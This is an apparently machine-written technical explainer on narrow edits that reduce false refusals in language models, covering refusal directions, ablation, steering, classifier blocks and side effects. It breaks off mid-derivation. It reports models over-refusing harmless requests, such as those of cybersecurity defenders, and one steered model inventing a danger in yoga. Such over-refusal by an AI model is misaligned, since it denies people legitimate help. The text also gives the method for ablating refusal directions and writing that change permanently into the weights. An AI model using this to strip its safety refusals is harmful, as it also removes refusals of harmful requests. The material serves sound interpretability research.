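# Narrow Edits to Remove Unwanted Refusals from Language Models, and Their Cost to General Capability

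## What a false refusal is and what it means to edit one out

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train the model on a large body of text, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. This later stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to decline requests for help with things such as violence, fraud and weapons. A false refusal occurs when the model declines a harmless request, as opposed to a true refusal, when the request is in fact harmful. Researchers also call false refusal over-refusal or exaggerated safety.

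The usual example of a false refusal involves the question "How do I kill a Python process?" Python is a programming language, and killing a process means stopping a running program. The question is harmless, but it resembles a question about killing a person, and *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows a model declining to answer it. *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) calls such requests pseudo-harmful and gives the example "how to kill a mosquito".

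Developers can try to fix false refusals by training the model again on better examples. They can also edit the trained model, which takes less compute, by finding the part of its internal computation that produces the unwanted refusals and changing only that part. But the same network also writes fluent prose, recalls facts, solves problems and refuses harmful requests, and the edit may interfere with any of these abilities.

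### How safety training catches harmless requests

Safety training works through examples. In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair harmful requests with written refusals and train the model to produce similar refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to the same request, and developers train the model towards the answers people prefer, which for harmful requests are usually refusals. Neither method supplies a rule for telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so the model has to learn one from the examples. If "kill" appears there mostly in requests about violence, refusing every request that contains the word fits the examples well.

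Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, call this lexical overfitting. They inferred it from the mistakes of the models they tested, such as Meta's Llama 2 refusing to explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. The developers had not published the training data, so the researchers could not check the inference against it. Shi and colleagues instead had two models classify sentences as safe or unsafe, and used the models' internals to estimate how much a word such as "kill" contributed to the verdict. The word contributed about as much in harmless sentences as in harmful ones, so the rest of the sentence had little effect on its importance.

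The wording of refusals in the training data also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. A typical refusal opens with a stock apology and then gives a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned four models on the same harmful requests with different versions of the refusals. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of the harmless questions in Röttger and colleagues' XSTest when trained on the apology and the reason together, and 71% when trained on the reason alone. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test set and rose from 2% to 6% on another. A plausible explanation, close to Kim and Kim's own, is that the apology is nearly the same for every harmful request, so the model can learn when to produce it from surface cues, whereas the reason has to fit the request. The result identifies one cause of false refusals, but the models were small and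 trained on only 256 safety examples, so it doesn't show how much that cause contributes in commercial models.

### False refusals in recent models

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models on requests that seem harmful but aren't, and found that newer versions of a model typically made fewer false refusals than older ones. Claude 2.1, an early Anthropic model, refused 73% of the full set of requests.

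Recent open models such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 still refuse some harmless requests. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless requests that such models refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that has no association with harm. This lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. Replacing a word that played no part in the refusal changed the rate by at most 2 points.

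The practical harm of false refusals is easiest to see in computer security, where defenders have to discuss attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI, analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Student teams in the competition protect live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 291 of them (12.2%). They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing weak points before an attacker can use them) and 34.3% of those about malware analysis, but none about reading logs. The 12.2% includes answers that deflected the question or were too generic to act on, so the share of outright refusals is probably lower. Campbell (2026) nevertheless describes the whole 12.2% as outright refusals in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a post on Scale's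 website.

The models refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", against 11.2% of requests without them. They also refused students who said they were authorised, for example by mentioning that they were on the defending team, more often than those who did not (21.8% against 11.6%). But trigger words do not explain most of the refusals. The published rates imply that only about one request in twenty contained the attack vocabulary, and that about 250 of the 291 refusals were of requests without it. Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict which requests the models would refuse. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a predictor given only the attack vocabulary and the claims of authorisation scored 0.57, while one that used a numerical summary of each request's meaning scored 0.83. The models seem to refuse requests close in meaning to an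 attack, and a single word may matter mainly because it moves a request closer.

The rates in the study were 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3 70B. All three models date from 2024, so it would be unwise to apply their 12.2% average to models on sale in late 2026.

### Refusals by the model and blocks by a filter

Some of what users now experience as refusal comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a model's requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with such classifiers in June 2026. Anthropic (2026) says in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it deliberately set them to block some requests that are likely benign, as a safety margin, and that to users this looks like the model refusing. In July, NDTV Profit (2026) reported complaints that Fable 5 would not explain how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly.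 Another user who asked about mitochondria got a notice that Fable's safeguards had flagged the message.

No edit to the model can remove such a block, because the block happens outside the model, so the classifier has to be improved instead. In August Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained the classifier, leaving Fable 5 itself unchanged. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model by about 85%. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

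Anthropic also trained Fable 5 itself to decline dangerous requests, and users can easily confuse these refusals with the classifier's blocks. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for programmers, states that classifier blocks are distinct from model refusals, yet Anthropic's programming interface returns both under the label "refusal". Anyone who counts refusals on a commercial service without checking the accompanying details may mix the two. Research on edits mostly avoids this problem because it uses open models, whose weights researchers can download and run without an outside filter.

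### What an edit changes

A language model consists of a stack of layers, usually several dozen. Text enters as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer computes a list of numbers called an activation, often several thousand numbers long, and passes it to the next layer. Activations exist only while the model runs, and they differ from text to text. The weights are the stored numbers that the layers use to compute activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every request.

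An edit can change a model's activations or its weights. Steering changes the activations while the model runs, usually by adding or removing a fixed vector, a list of numbers as long as the activation itself. The vector marks a direction in the space of possible activations. If activations lie further along some direction when the model is about to refuse, removing their component along that direction, which researchers call ablation, may prevent the refusal. A weight edit changes the model's stored numbers directly, without further training. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) reduce false refusals by ablating one direction. They show that ablating it during every run is equivalent to writing the change into the weights once.

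How much an edit touches is its scope, and an edit can be broad or narrow in four respects.

Edits differ in which requests they affect. Many change how the model processes every request, even ones about recipes or taxes. Others have a gate, a test that determines whether the edit applies to each request.

An edit may also act at one layer or at all of them, and remove one direction or many. Even with a single vector, the choice of layers depends on the purpose. Following earlier work, Wang and colleagues add a refusal vector at one layer to increase refusals, but ablate it at all layers to reduce them.

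Edits also vary in strength. Researchers can remove all or part of a direction, or scale the vector they add up or down. Strength matters most for ambiguous requests. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to cut off the head of a fish. A cautious model warns about the fish's health, while a less cautious one answers the question.

A weight edit is also more permanent than steering. An operator can switch steering off or use it only for some customers, while a weight edit stays in the model and every copy of it until someone restores the old weights. But a weight edit needs no extra computation when the model runs.

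An edit can be narrow in one respect and broad in others. The method that Wang and colleagues call surgical removes only one direction, but it does so at all layers and for every token of every request, and the change is permanent if the user writes it into the weights. Unrelated abilities may depend on the same layers and directions, so a broader edit has more chances to damage them.

### What the tests contain

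Researchers judge an edit by running the model on the same sets of requests before and after the edit. The main measure is the compliance rate, the share of requests in a set that the model answers. The edit should raise this rate on pseudo-harmful requests.

Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest's 250 harmless questions by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word that has a second, harmless meaning, some use a figure of speech such as "killing time", and others ask about a video game or for the definition of a crime. XSTest also has 200 harmful questions for contrast, which can differ from the harmless ones by only a word or two, such as "person" instead of "Python process". For OKTest, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 write 300 harmless test questions around a list of harmful-sounding words, then checked them.

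OR-Bench is far larger, with 80,000 requests in ten categories such as violence and privacy. Cui and colleagues used a lightly restricted model to write harmful requests and turn each into harmless lookalikes, then kept those that at least two of three judging models considered safe. About 1,000 of them form a hard subset that several large models had refused. The benchmark also includes 600 harmful requests to detect models that answer everything. PHTest, from An and colleagues, also contains automatically generated requests, and Hugging Face's *PHTest* (2024) lists about 3,270 of them. Its project page says that controversial requests are labeled separately, which is useful because people disagree about what is harmless. Cui and colleagues count a refusal as false whenever a safe and plausible answer is possible, so a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for should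 get an answer.

The compliance rate also depends on how refusals are counted. When Röttger and colleagues checked Llama 2's answers to their harmless questions by hand, they found full or partial refusals in 59.6% of cases. Searching the same answers for stock phrases such as "I cannot" gave 48.4%, and using GPT-4 as a judge gave 36%.

A common test for true refusals is JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. The model's compliance rate on these should stay low. This check is essential because a model can lose its false refusals by refusing fewer requests of every kind. In Cui and colleagues' comparison, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

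General capability means knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following on tasks unrelated to refusal. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and GSM8K tests reasoning with school-level arithmetic problems in words. For fluency, researchers often report perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts an existing text, such as a set of Wikipedia articles. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it is

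$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. Lower is better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 2. A related measure, KL divergence, compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the edit. Wang and colleagues used it as a filter, and discarded any candidate vector that shifted the probabilities for the first token of an answer by more than 0.2.

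The tests suggest that a harmless edit must at least preserve the refusal of harmful requests, general capability, and coherence, which means that the text stays fluent, consistent and on the subject. They leave open how large a change can be ignored, and whether gains on one task may offset losses on another. For example, when Kim and Kim retrained Llama without the stock apology in its training data, its average over six capability tests was less than one point lower, a difference they call negligible, but its MMLU score alone was almost six points lower.

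## How refusal is represented inside a model

A narrow edit can remove false refusals and keep true ones only if the model represents the two at least partly differently. If the question about killing a Python process and a question about killing a person led to refusal through exactly the same pattern of activations, removing that pattern would make the model answer both. If their patterns had nothing in common, an edit could remove one and leave the other alone. A gate has the same limitation, because it needs some signal that separates harmless requests from harmful ones.

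The models researchers have studied fall between these extremes. Researchers still disagree about how much the two kinds of refusal share, and the answer depends partly on how they look for the pattern.

### Finding a direction from two sets of requests

The usual method compares averages. Researchers run the model on two sets of requests, $A$ and $B$, and record the activation $\mathbf{x}$ at one layer and one token of each request. They then subtract the mean for $B$ from the mean for $A$:

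$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\mathbf{x}(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\mathbf{x}(b),$$

where $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the numbers of requests in the sets. The result is called the difference-in-means direction. With harmful requests in $A$ and harmless ones in $B$, it gives a direction for refusal in general. With falsely refused requests in $A$, it gives a candidate direction for false refusals.

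The method captures every average difference between the two sets, including those unrelated to refusal. For example, pseudo-harmful requests contain more violent words than ordinary ones, which also affects the vector. Researchers therefore test a direction by adding it to the activations or removing it and checking whether the model's refusals change.

Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. The square of the cosine gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. For a cosine of 0.5, that share is a quarter.

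### The single-direction finding

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported that one direction largely governs refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse even harmless ones. When the researchers added it to Google's Gemma 7B, the model refused to list the health benefits of yoga and invented a reason, that yoga could be dangerous.

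There is similar evidence for newer models. Zhang and colleagues made eight models more likely to refuse by inserting text into requests, then subtracted each model's own refusal direction while it processed the request. This undid between 41% (in a Llama model) and 92% (in Qwen3.5-0.8B and a Phi model) of the increase in refusals. Adding the direction to the original requests raised the refusal rate by 4 to 39 percentage points, while random directions of the same length changed it by at most 2 points. One direction clearly has a large effect on false refusals. But more than half of the increase remained in the Llama model, which could mean that other directions contribute or that the researchers subtracted too little.

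If one direction produced both true and false refusals, an edit to it could only make the model more or less likely to refuse overall. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that the difference-in-means vectors for the two kinds of refusal overlap, and removing the unmodified false-refusal vector also weakens true refusals.

### Several directions that control refusal

More than one direction may control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for additional ones in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They used gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections used to train neural networks, instead of comparing averages. They looked for directions that make refusal steadily more likely when added, and that affect refusals but barely change the answers to harmless requests when removed.

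They found whole cones of such directions. A cone consists of all the vectors

$$\mathbf{r} = \lambda_1\mathbf{b}_1 + \lambda_2\mathbf{b}_2 + \dots + \lambda_n\mathbf{b}_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

except zero, where the $\mathbf{b}_i$ are perpendicular to one another and $n$ is the number of dimensions. Any mixture of the basic vectors also controls refusal, as long as none of them enters with a minus sign. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. They checked each cone by drawing 256 directions from it at random. In cones with more dimensions, more of these directions had only a weak effect, and this decline came sooner in small Qwen models than in large ones. Five is therefore not a count of separate refusal mechanisms.

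Perpendicular directions may also depend on each other. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing either the difference-in-means direction or a refusal direction perpendicular to it weakened the other in later layers, because each layer's non-linear transformations can mix the two. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence, which two directions meet if removing one leaves the cosine between the activation and the other unchanged at every layer.

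Several directions came close to this standard and still affected refusal, although the effect weakened as the search went on. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had a larger effect than removing one. This supports the view that refusal has more than one mechanism. However, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all the directions towards the same example answers, and they acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

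Having several directions to choose from is useful for editing because their side effects differ. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, removing the difference-in-means direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the direction found by gradient descent lowered it only to 56.7. Across seven models, the drop was 40% smaller on average with the gradient descent direction. On XSTest, using that direction also gave more refusals of harmful requests at any given rate of false refusals.

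Geometrically different directions can have much the same effect. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied directions for 11 categories of refusal, including false refusal, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The cosines between these directions were mostly 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any of them made the models refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. The refusals differed mainly in wording, with some directions producing safety warnings and others producing statements that the model isn't human.

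In their main results, Joad and colleagues steered the models so strongly that they refused nearly everything, so those results could hardly have revealed a more selective direction. But the same general pattern held across a range of strengths. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent activations with a few features out of many thousands. The categories shared a small core of features, and each had some of its own. This would explain why the directions differ in geometry and style but have similar effects on the refusal rate.

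### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

A false refusal may occur because the model represents a harmless request as harmful, or the model may represent the request as harmless and refuse anyway. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined this in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with fixed markers that the chat format adds.

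At each position they computed the mean activation $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{1}$ of harmful requests that the model refused, and the mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{0}$ of harmless requests that it answered. They then gave every other request the score

$$s = \cos(\mathbf{x}, \boldsymbol{\mu}_{1}) - \cos(\mathbf{x}, \boldsymbol{\mu}_{0}),$$

which is positive when the request's activation $\mathbf{x}$ is closer to the refused harmful ones. The informative cases are those in which the model behaved wrongly. At the end of the request, falsely refused requests were on average closer to the harmless group, and harmful requests that the model had answered were closer to the harmful group. At the end of the prompt, the pattern reversed. Activations there grouped by whether the model refused, regardless of whether the request was harmful.

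Zhao and colleagues concluded that the models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each, and on Llama 2 the two had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. The harmfulness directions also varied more between types of harm than the refusal directions did.

Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, each at its most effective layer. To tell their effects apart, Zhao and colleagues added a question after each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. For harmless requests, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed many of these answers to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally did not.

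The two directions clearly do different things. Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged is less certain, because a push towards refusal might favour the word "No" regardless of that assessment.

Zhao and colleagues also built a classifier from the harmfulness score at the end of the request, averaged over all layers. Among XSTest questions that the models had falsely refused, it classified 100% as harmless for Llama 2, 91.6% for Qwen2 and 78.5% for Llama 3. In most of these cases, the models refused even though their activations indicated that the request was harmless. This fits the lexical overfitting explanation, in which surface features of a request trigger the refusal. About a fifth of Llama 3's false refusals seem to involve a wrong assessment of harm, though the exact share depends on the classifier's cut-off of zero,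 which the researchers did not tune.

This is encouraging for narrow edits because the activations already contain the information needed to recognise most false refusals before the model begins its answer, even though the model doesn't use it.

### Refusals unrelated to safety

Models also refuse for reasons other than safety, such as an operator's instructions. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, compared these refusals with those that come from safety training. They asked how many directions an edit needs to control each kind in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B, a number they call the steering dimensionality. Control should improve with each added direction up to that number and hardly at all beyond it.

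For safety refusals, researchers used the differences in activation between 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests. For refusals in general contexts, they had a model write both refusals and helpful answers to the same harmless questions, and used the differences in activation between 200 such pairs. They then used three statistical methods to extract one, two, three or five directions from each set.

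They then added the directions on 50 harmless requests, to see whether the model would start refusing. They removed the directions on four further sets of 50:

- harmful requests alone
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse harmful requests
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything
- harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything

An answer counted as a success only if the refusal behaviour changed as intended and the text stayed coherent. Another language model judged both.

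One direction was enough to control safety refusals in both Qwen and Llama, and adding more directions had little further effect. Three statistical methods each produced a different direction. All three directions worked about equally well in Qwen, as did two of the three in Llama. This agrees with Wollschläger and colleagues' finding that the refusal direction is not unique.

Refusals in general contexts were much harder to control, and even five directions did not control them reliably. In Llama, removing these directions had little effect on any of the four test sets. In Qwen, removing them changed the refusals but also made many answers incoherent. Removing the directions for safety refusals also did little to stop the models from following instructions to refuse.

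Joad and colleagues found a similar separation with requests that were incomplete or beyond a model's abilities. After they removed a direction derived from safety refusals, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of these requests.

The contrast between one direction and more than five may partly reflect the study's design. Wang, Miehling and colleagues took the safety directions from the end of the request, before the model answered, and the general directions from the end of the finished answer, where its content also affects the activations. They also did not test pseudo-harmful requests. False refusals of such requests come from safety training, so they probably resemble the safety refusals that one direction can control. That would make them easy to reduce but hard to separate from true refusals.

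### Why a vector with many coordinates is still one direction

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, question the single-direction finding on other grounds. They computed a steering vector for refusals on politically sensitive topics in Qwen3-Next-80B, a much larger model than most in this research. At layer 42, where the vector tracked refusals best, its ten largest coordinates held only 1.9% of its total magnitude. They conclude that information about refusal is distributed across many dimensions "rather than concentrated in a single direction".

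This conclusion confuses coordinates with directions. A vector's coordinates are the separate numbers that make it up, and a vector is one direction however many of them are large. In a plane, the vector $(1, 0)$ has one non-zero coordinate and $(1, 1)$ has two, but each points in a single direction. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give the second vector only one non-zero coordinate without changing where it points. The single-direction claim concerns how far an activation $\mathbf{x}$ lies along a vector $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ of length one, which is

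$$\hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \mathbf{x} = \sum_i \hat{r}_i x_i.$$

The sum may include thousands of coordinates, but it is a single number. If changing that number is enough to control refusal, then refusal can be controlled along one direction.

The 1.9% figure is also about what chance would produce. In a space of 2,000 dimensions, the ten largest coordinates of a random direction would hold about 2% of its magnitude, measured as the sum of absolute values. Still, because the ten largest coordinates hold so little of the direction, an editor can't expect to remove these refusals by changing a few individual coordinates.

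In the same analysis, the position of layer 42 activations along the vector correlated at 0.835 with a score for how strongly the model refused. That position therefore accounts for about 70% of the variation in the score (0.835 squared). The rest could come from other directions, non-linear effects or noise in the score. Refuting the single-direction claim would require showing that other directions also control refusal, as Wollschläger and colleagues did.

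### What each picture predicts for narrow edits

If a single direction controls all safety refusals, weakening it reduces false refusals of harmless requests but also true refusals of harmful ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reports this effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the general refusal direction cut false refusals from 55% to 25%, but also cut refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20%. An edit of this kind is useful only if weakening the direction slightly removes many false refusals before true refusals begin to fall.

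If several directions control refusal, an editor can look for one that affects false refusals more than true ones, or one that can be edited with less damage elsewhere. The editor can't identify it from geometry alone, because perpendicular directions can interact in later layers and directions with moderate cosine similarity can have nearly the same effect. The editor therefore has to measure true refusals and general capability after each edit.

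Because harmfulness and refusal are represented separately, a more selective edit might weaken refusal only when the activations indicate a harmless request. Removing the refusal direction for every request would also make the model answer requests that it represents as harmful. The selective edit would not fix false refusals in which the model represents a harmless request as harmful.

Maskey and colleagues also propose that false refusals may have no common direction. In their experiments, the activations of falsely refused requests stayed close to those of answered requests for the same task, such as translation, and the direction between the two differed from task to task. At layer 17, the average false-refusal direction had a cosine of 0.41 with the general refusal direction, so only about 17% of its squared length lay along the general direction. An edit might therefore remove false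 refusals while preserving true ones, but if the direction varies by task, a single vector would fix some false refusals and miss others.

The evidence for this last account is limited. The main data contained only 48 false refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative). Maskey and colleagues also counted the model's refusal to translate a question about making chlorine gas as false, though some people would consider it reasonable.

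Model size may also matter. García-Ferrero and colleagues found that their edit preserved refusals of harmful requests much better in the 80-billion-parameter model than in two 4-billion-parameter models. They suspect that larger models keep different kinds of refusal further apart, but they did not test this directly, and the models differ in more than size. Most work on the geometry of refusal uses models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so if they are right, it may be possible to edit large models more narrowly than that work suggests.

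## Why editing one behaviour can damage others

An edit that prevents refusals by removing a direction also changes any other computation that uses part of that direction. A short calculation gives the size of this side effect.

### How an edit to refusal reaches other abilities

Suppose that a later layer needs to know whether a text contains a sum to work out. In the simplest case, it measures how far the activation $\mathbf{x}$ lies along some direction $\mathbf{c}$, which gives the number $\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{x}$. Call this number the layer's reading. If an editor ablates a direction $\mathbf{r}$ of length one, the activation becomes

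$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{r},$$

and the reading changes by

$$\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{x}' - \mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{x} = -(\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{r})(\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{x}).$$

If the editor instead adds the vector $\alpha\mathbf{r}$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, the reading changes by $\alpha(\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{r})$.

Both results contain the overlap $\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{r}$, which is the cosine similarity if $\mathbf{c}$ also has length one. The side effect of ablation also depends on $\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, how much of the direction the activation contains, which varies between inputs. The side effect of addition doesn't depend on $\mathbf{x}$, so a request for a recipe gets the same shift as a request about killing a process.

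For example, suppose an activation has $\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{x} = 10$ and the overlap is 0.2. Ablation changes the reading by $-0.2 \times 10 = -2$, so a reading of 5 becomes 3, which may or may not change the model's answer. If the overlap is zero, the reading stays at 5 however much of the direction the activation contains.

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes the common hypothesis that behaviours and concepts lie along approximately perpendicular directions, which would make their overlaps small. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, so if there are more behaviours and concepts than that, some must overlap. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.016, which would reduce the change in the example from 2 to 0.16.

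Joad and colleagues' cosine similarities for different kinds of refusal show that the directions for related behaviours overlap far more than random directions do. An edit to false refusals is therefore more likely to disturb true refusals than to disturb arithmetic. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) makes the same point about steering in general, which can alter behaviours close to the target while unrelated abilities look intact.

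### Strength, layers and always-on use

If the editor removes only a fraction $\beta$ of the component along $\mathbf{r}$, the side effect shrinks in proportion, to $-\beta(\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{r})(\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{x})$. Whether the model refuses, however, is closer to yes-or-no. Once an edit is strong enough to stop a false refusal, making it stronger adds damage without further benefit.

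Removing several perpendicular directions adds one such term for each direction. These terms can partly cancel, but each extra direction may also overlap with something useful.

The number of layers edited affects addition and ablation differently. Each layer adds its output to the activation, so a vector added at one layer remains there for the layers after it. Adding the same vector at ten layers can produce a shift up to ten times as large, if the layers don't counteract it. Ablation doesn't accumulate, because removing a component that is already gone does nothing. But ablation at every layer also removes whatever later layers add along $\mathbf{r}$, and it changes the input to every layer that uses the direction. An edit near the end of the model affects only the few layers that follow.

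An always-on edit also has side effects on requests that don't need it. If a model falsely refuses one request in a thousand, the edit shifts the model's activations on the other 999 as well. A gate avoids this by not applying the edit to those requests.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) calls steering's effect on behaviours other than the target a cross-effect, and tries to predict its size and sign before anyone steers the model. For a layer that takes a simple linear reading, the formula already gives both, since they are the size and sign of $\alpha(\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{r})$.

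The formula is only a first approximation, because real layers are not linear. It predicts that adding a vector shifts every input the same way, but *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that 29% to 43% of samples moved opposite to the intended direction, depending on the type of prompt used to build the vector. Side effects probably vary across inputs too, so an average near zero could hide large changes in both directions.

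Even a perpendicular direction isn't completely safe to remove, because most current models rescale activations to a standard length before a layer uses them. If an activation has length 50 and the removed component has length 10, the remainder has length of about 49, and rescaling makes everything left in it about 2% larger than it would have been without the edit. This effect is harmless when the removed component is small compared with the whole activation, but it grows quickly as the component gets larger.

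### When ablation spares ordinary inputs

Ablation has an advantage over addition because it hardly changes inputs that contain little of the direction. Suppose a request for a recipe has $\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{x} = 0.1$, and $\mathbf{r}$ has an overlap of 0.2 with another direction. Ablating $\mathbf{r}$ then changes the reading along that other direction by only 0.02. This may be one reason Wang, Hu and colleagues measured less damage to general capability from ablating a refusal vector than from adding one.

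The advantage disappears if ordinary inputs also lie far along the direction. The difference-in-means method can't rule this out, because it uses only the difference between two averages. Suppose that falsely refused requests average 14 along $\mathbf{r}$ and ordinary requests average 10. The averages differ by 4, but ablation sets both to zero, which moves ordinary requests by 10 on average. With an overlap of 0.2, this shifts their reading by an average of $-2$. The later layers adapted to values around 10 during training, so a value of zero may disrupt them as much as a value of 20 would.

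An editor can check for this problem by measuring the average $m$ of $\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ on ordinary text before making the edit. If $m$ is far from zero, the edit can reset the component to $m$ instead of removing it:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{x} - m)\,\mathbf{r}.$$

The side effect is then $-(\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{r})(\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{x} - m)$, which averages to zero over ordinary inputs. The edit still affects individual inputs for which $\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is far from the average, $m$. This average may also differ between layers and between kinds of text, so the editor would have to measure it for each layer, on text similar to what the model will process.

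### Writing ablation into the weights

A permanent change to the weights may seem riskier than steering, but for ablation the two have the same effect. Wang and colleagues prove this from the way a layer is built. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Each block ends by multiplying an internal vector $\mathbf{z}$ by a weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$ and adding the result to the activation. Ablating $\mathbf{r}$ from that result gives

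$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{r}\mathbf{r}^{\top}\mathbf{W}\mathbf{z} = (\mathbf{W} - \mathbf{r}\mathbf{r}^{\top}\mathbf{W})\,\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{W}'\mathbf{z}.$$

The editor can therefore compute $\mathbf{W}'$ once, store it in place of $\mathbf{W}$ and run the model normally. A small example shows the two routes to the same answer. Let

$$\mathbf{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \mathbf{z} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \mathbf{r} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

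The block outputs $(4, 6)$, and ablating $\mathbf{r}$ while the model runs changes this to $(0, 6)$. Writing the ablation into the weights sets the top row of $\mathbf{W}$ to zero, which also gives $(0, 6)$.

An activation is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the blocks so far. To match ablation at every layer and token, an edit has to change every matrix that contributes to this sum, including the one that supplies the initial vectors. The edited model then computes the same activations as the original model under ablation, apart from rounding, and gets the same scores on any test.

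If an ablated model gets worse at arithmetic, the cause is what the editor removed and how widely, so the same ablation at run time would have done the same harm. A weight edit that overlaps little with other behaviours can therefore do less damage than a strong steering vector.

Steering is still easier to reverse than a weight edit, and an operator can limit it to some requests. To undo a weight edit, the operator needs a copy of the original weights, or at least the vector $\mathbf{r}^{\top}\mathbf{W}$ for each matrix, because the edited weights no longer contain this information.

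### Damage from editing facts

The longest-running research on the side effects of weight edits is about editing facts. A developer may want to correct an outdated fact without retraining the whole model. Common methods treat a matrix $\mathbf{W}$ in a feed-forward block as a lookup table. An input vector $\mathbf{k}$, called a key, represents a subject and a relation, such as a country and "has as its capital". The output $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{k}$ represents the answer.

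To make a key $\mathbf{k}_1$ return a new answer $\mathbf{v}_1$, the editor adds a matrix $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ to the weights. The smallest change that achieves this is

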